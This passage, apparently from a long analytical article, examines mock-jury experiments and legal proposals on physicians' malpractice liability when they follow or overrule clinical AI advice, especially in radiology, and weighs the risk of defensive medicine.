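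These physicians worked at academic hospitals and volunteered without pay, and many may never have served as a court's expert. A real expert would study the full medical record and write a reasoned opinion. The result still has some relevance to American trials, where physicians testify for both sides. If American physicians share these views, a defendant who accepted unusual AI advice should have little trouble finding a credible expert to defend the decision.

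Both studies use one cancer case and one drug, and they share three authors. Participants might react differently to an emergency, or to a diagnosis that the physician could have checked.

### How the designs compare with Robertson's

Robertson's jury experiments did not involve AI advice, so their results can't confirm or contradict Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's findings. But comparing the methods shows what the AI experiments leave out.

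Tobia's participants read a written case with no witnesses, while Robertson's mock jurors saw something much closer to a trial. In *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* (2019), Robertson, Yokum and Palmer used a 32-minute malpractice video with opening and closing statements, two experts under cross-examination and a judge's instructions. Written cases make large samples easier to afford. Tobia and colleagues analyzed responses from 1,356 people in four groups, whereas Robertson and Yokum divided 275 among several versions of their video trial.

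Robertson's malpractice experiments kept the medical care constant and varied what happened around the trial, such as whether an expert was blinded or whether jurors had read a damaging article about the defendant. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer varied what the physician did, so only their design can show how a physician's choice affects blame, the question that matters for deference to AI.

Robertson's work is more informative about outcomes because his mock jurors decided whether the physician was negligent and, if so, awarded damages. A rating of 3.87 out of 7 does not show how many people would have voted against the physician or how much they would have awarded. In their chapter on deliberating juries, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), Wright, Robertson and Yokum found that blinding an expert had very substantial effects on the discussion. Neither chemotherapy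 study included discussion among participants.

Robertson's closest experiment in method is *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), which also used written cases and surveyed 2,675 US adults in early 2021. Telling respondents that the AI was more accurate raised their odds of choosing it by 48 percent. The chemotherapy studies did not vary Oncology-AI's accuracy, so they can't show whether jurors would forgive a physician for overriding a system that often makes mistakes. Bernstein's radiology team gave some mock jurors an AI system's error rate, and Bettelheim reported that fewer of them then ruled against the physician.

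## Radiology mock-jury studies and physicians' incentives to defer to AI

Radiology has adopted AI faster than most of medicine, and missed findings are already the main reason radiologists are sued. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71 percent of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 28 percent in other specialties.

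Bernstein's team has run two experiments on this kind of lawsuit. The team asked for a yes-or-no verdict instead of a rating. Unlike the chemotherapy studies, the first experiment included a version without AI.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

The first experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, had 1,334 participants, all adults living in the United States. It used two cases. In one, a radiologist misses a brain bleed on the CT scan of a patient with a suspected stroke, who suffers irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist misses a lung cancer, and the patient dies after the delay in treatment. Participants answered the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, who was the patient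 or the patient's family.

A total of 652 people read the brain-bleed case and 682 read the cancer case. Each case had five versions, so about 130 people read each one. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff:

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
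| AI also found nothing, and jurors learned that 1% of its "nothing found" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged the abnormality, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with having no AI, overruling a correct AI flag raised the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Chance would rarely produce differences that large. When the AI also missed the abnormality, the share was slightly lower than with no AI, but chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.33 and P = 0.77). With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a 10-point benefit to the radiologist.

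The radiologist missed a real abnormality in every version, so participants never judged a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a patient through a needless biopsy. In the chemotherapy experiments, physicians who accepted bad advice received better ratings than those who rejected good advice. This suggests that jurors might also forgive a radiologist who followed a false alarm, but choosing a drug dose is a different kind of decision.

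The penalty may also have little to do with AI. Jurors already find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them, according to the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who is quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. The article attributes much of this difficulty to hindsight bias. An AI flag makes the defense harder because it proves that the abnormality was detectable at the time. A colleague's warning might do the same, but neither this experiment nor the chemotherapy studies tested one.

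### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The table's two error rates are the false omission rate, which is the share of an AI system's "nothing found" results that are wrong, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of its "abnormality found" results that are wrong. The team told jurors the false omission rate only if they had read that the AI found nothing, and the false discovery rate only if they had read that it flagged the scan.

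In the brain-bleed case, disclosing the AI's false discovery rate cut support for the plaintiff by 24 points, to roughly the level with no AI, and disclosing its false omission rate cut support by 16. In the cancer case, the reductions were only 6 and 7 points, which are within the range of chance for groups of this size. The team suggested that participants might have seen the two illnesses and outcomes as differing in severity. Until someone repeats the experiment with other cases, a defense lawyer can't count on error rates to offset the AI's effect on jurors.

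In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein said that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that learning otherwise makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. That explains the false discovery rate finding well, but the false omission rate finding less well, because a system that is wrong in only 1 percent of its negative results sounds excellent. Jurors may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

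An AI system's false discovery rate and false omission rate depend heavily on how common the abnormality is. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the system catches 90 percent of the bleeds and correctly clears 95 percent of the normal scans. It flags 450 of the 500 bleeds, along with 475 of the 9,500 normal scans, so its false discovery rate is 475 out of 925, or about 51 percent. It misses 50 bleeds and correctly clears 9,025 scans, so its false omission rate is about half a percent. A lawyer could truthfully say that about half of the system's flags are wrong, or that it catches nine bleeds in ten, and jurors would probably hear both descriptions, one from each side.

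It is also debatable whether a 50 percent false discovery rate should excuse the radiologist. If half the flags are correct, a flag is a strong reason to look again, particularly before a treatment that can make a bleed worse. The radiologist has also seen the scan, which could justify a lower estimate of the chance of a bleed in this patient. But jurors who hear that flags are "wrong half the time" may conclude that the flag was worthless, even though it raised the chance of a bleed far above that of an ordinary scan.

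The experiment tested only one value of each rate, so nobody knows whether jurors would be harsher if 10 percent of flags were false than if 90 percent were, as sensible incentives would require.

### Reading the scan twice

The second experiment, which the team published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reused the brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan in both versions, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The treating physician then gave the patient t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleed worse.

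In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it; in the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again after seeing the flag. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) after the double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

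The single-reading figure is close to the previous year's 72.9 percent, so the penalty for overruling a correct flag appeared again in a new sample. Double reading reduced support for the plaintiff to about the level seen without AI.

Why it helped is less clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. The second explanation doesn't fit well, since this radiologist rejected the AI's answer. Jurors may have thought that one look was careless after a warning. The two versions also differed in the number of readings and whether the first one came before the flag, so we can't tell from the result whether two readings after the flag would protect a radiologist equally well.

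Participants read beforehand that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists", which resembles the older customary-practice test. No expert told them what radiologists ordinarily do. At a real trial, an expert might testify that reading once with AI is now routine, which would make a single reading seem less careless.

Double reading takes longer, but Bernstein and colleagues expect it to improve accuracy by reducing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without proper scrutiny. The best way to compare workflows is to have radiologists read the same scans under each one, but such studies take a lot of time and money, according to a commentary in AJMC (2026). If double reading does improve accuracy, it would protect radiologists by preventing some injuries and reducing the blame for the rest. It is also unknown whether double reading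 helps when the AI finds nothing.

### From blame to legal risk

These percentages, like the chemotherapy ratings, measure how participants assigned blame after a patient was harmed. A radiologist's total liability risk from overruling AI flags also depends on how often the flags are right and how often injured patients sue.

Suppose a radiologist would overrule 1,000 AI flags, of which 5 percent mark real abnormalities, and that all 50 resulting misses reach a verdict. If plaintiffs win 72.9 percent of the time, they win about 36 cases. If they win 50 percent of the time, as they might if the AI had also missed the abnormality, they win 25. The radiologist could avoid all 50 misses by following every flag, but this would lead to 950 needless follow-ups.

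The example overstates the number of losses, because many injured patients never sue and most claims settle. If only one miss in ten reached a verdict, the 36 losses would fall to fewer than four. The share of mock jurors who side with a plaintiff is also not the rate at which real juries find for plaintiffs, and real juries have tended to favor physicians.

However, AI could also make lawsuits more likely. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article. A lawyer would be more willing to take a case if those records showed that the radiologist had dismissed a correct warning.

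Even a small legal risk can lead a radiologist to order a follow-up, because the burden falls mostly on others. Patients go through the extra scans and worry, and they or their insurers pay. This incentive would exist even without the extra blame for contradicting AI. At a 50 percent loss rate, following every flag would still spare the radiologist in the example 25 lost lawsuits, and the extra blame adds 11 more.

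The assumption that 5 percent of overruled flags are real may be too high. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* reports that AI disagreed with the original report on 5,289 of 25,104 chest X-rays. An outside radiologist supplied by the AI vendor found a clinically relevant miss in only 47 of those disagreements, or 0.9 percent. At that rate, 1,000 overruled flags would include about nine real abnormalities, so obeying them all would mean about 991 needless follow-ups. But the outside radiologist reviewed the disagreements by rereading the images, without calling patients back. A second look by a colleague could likewise catch some of the misses with far fewer needless follow-ups than obeying every flag.

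### Useful deference or defensive medicine?

Some of this pressure to defer to AI is useful. In the illustrative example, following the AI's flags spares 50 patients a missed abnormality, with 19 needless follow-ups for each patient spared. That is worthwhile if a miss means brain damage and the follow-up is a careful second look. Malpractice law is supposed to make physicians take warnings seriously, and a radiologist who dismisses a correct one should at least have to explain why. The double-reading result also suggests that jurors will forgive a radiologist who disagrees with AI after an evident effort to check.

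Following up on every flag is harder to justify when the follow-up is a lung biopsy or when fewer flags are real. It is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, or about 110 times as bad at the rate of real flags in the chest X-ray study. The law doesn't make the radiologist weigh these harms, because a patient who has an unnecessary scan but isn't injured has no grounds to sue.

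The result could be more defensive medicine, in which physicians order tests or treatment mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Bernstein raised this concern with Bettelheim. Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then face anxiety, discomfort and higher medical bills because of the radiologist's caution.

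Radiologists also get little credit for correctly overruling the AI. In the example, jurors see only the radiologist's 50 mistakes, never the 950 flags the radiologist rightly overrules. A false discovery rate can give jurors some sense of the cases they don't see, which is the best argument for telling them the rate.

When AI flags are rarely right, they seem more likely to encourage defensive medicine than useful deference, because radiologists have the same reason to obey them however few patients benefit. How much radiologists respond to this incentive is unknown, since both experiments measured jurors' opinions rather than radiologists' behavior. There is reason to expect some response. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that physicians have changed their behavior in response to perceived legal risk. In a survey of breast imaging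 specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### Whether to use AI in the first place

A physician who worries about contradicting AI might avoid consulting it. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh model that choice mathematically. A physician must choose between a standard and a nonstandard treatment without knowing for certain which is better for the patient. The physician first decides whether to use an AI system, which gives an informative but imperfect signal, and then whether to follow its advice. Income and expected liability influence both decisions.

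Dai and Singh compare two liability rules. Under the prevailing rule, a physician is liable when nonstandard treatment harms the patient, and the AI's signal is evidence for one side or the other. Under the emerging rule, the AI's recommendation becomes the standard of care, so a physician is liable for harm only if the treatment departed from it.

Under both rules, physicians in the model use AI too much in easy cases. A physician who is almost sure of the right treatment can collect the fee for using AI and ignore its recommendation, which will probably match the physician's choice anyway. A slightly less certain physician may follow the AI for legal protection, even though their own judgment was good enough. In harder cases, where AI could help more, physicians may avoid using it because it might give an unwelcome recommendation.

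Better AI can make this avoidance worse, because a physician who intends to ignore the AI faces more liability when a more accurate system disagrees. Making AI the standard of care reduces overuse and underuse for some patients and increases them for others, so neither rule is better for everyone. Dai and Singh also find that physicians overuse AI less if insurers pay for it only when the physician follows its advice. That policy might save money, but it would give physicians a financial reason to defer to AI as well as a legal one.

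Mock jurors in the radiology experiment punished the radiologist for contradicting a correct AI system, as the emerging rule would, but did not clearly protect a radiologist who agreed with a mistaken one. They therefore followed neither rule. This combination is the worst one for radiologists who expect to overrule most AI flags, and it gives them a reason to prefer working without AI.

The model has limits as a guide to radiology because it concerns treatment choices and assumes that the physician decides whether to use AI. A hospital may decide that for its radiologists, who can then only follow or overrule the AI's flag. Tacconelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They concluded from their dosage experiment that malpractice law need not be a barrier to using AI, but the experiment had no version without AI.

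### Proposals to shift the burden

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, which Bettelheim quotes, a group at Johns Hopkins argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see physicians as controlling the technology. The group noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology.

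The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to change who pays when clinical AI harms patients by dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Its framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms through which a vendor can pass the cost of a lawsuit to its customers.

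In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the group also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and others that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

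The main objection to a liability shield is that it would weaken a physician's reason to check the AI's output, when the physician may be the last person able to catch a mistake. The AMA's best reply is that physicians sometimes can't check. For example, an AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may have no way to verify what data it used. Liability can't make physicians catch errors they can't detect, but that justifies a narrower shield than one covering every intended use.

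The shield could also leave injured patients with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. If a new law protected the doctor as well, the patient's family might get nothing. The AMA wants to make developers and vendors responsible, and a legislature that passed the shield without that part would leave patients worse off.

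The shield would probably not help the radiologist in Bernstein's experiments, who caused harm by overruling an AI that had correctly flagged the bleed. Protecting physicians when the AI is wrong, but not when they wrongly reject its advice, would give them another reason to defer to it. The disclosure requirement would help physicians more, because it could give the defense the error rates that made jurors in the brain-bleed case more lenient.
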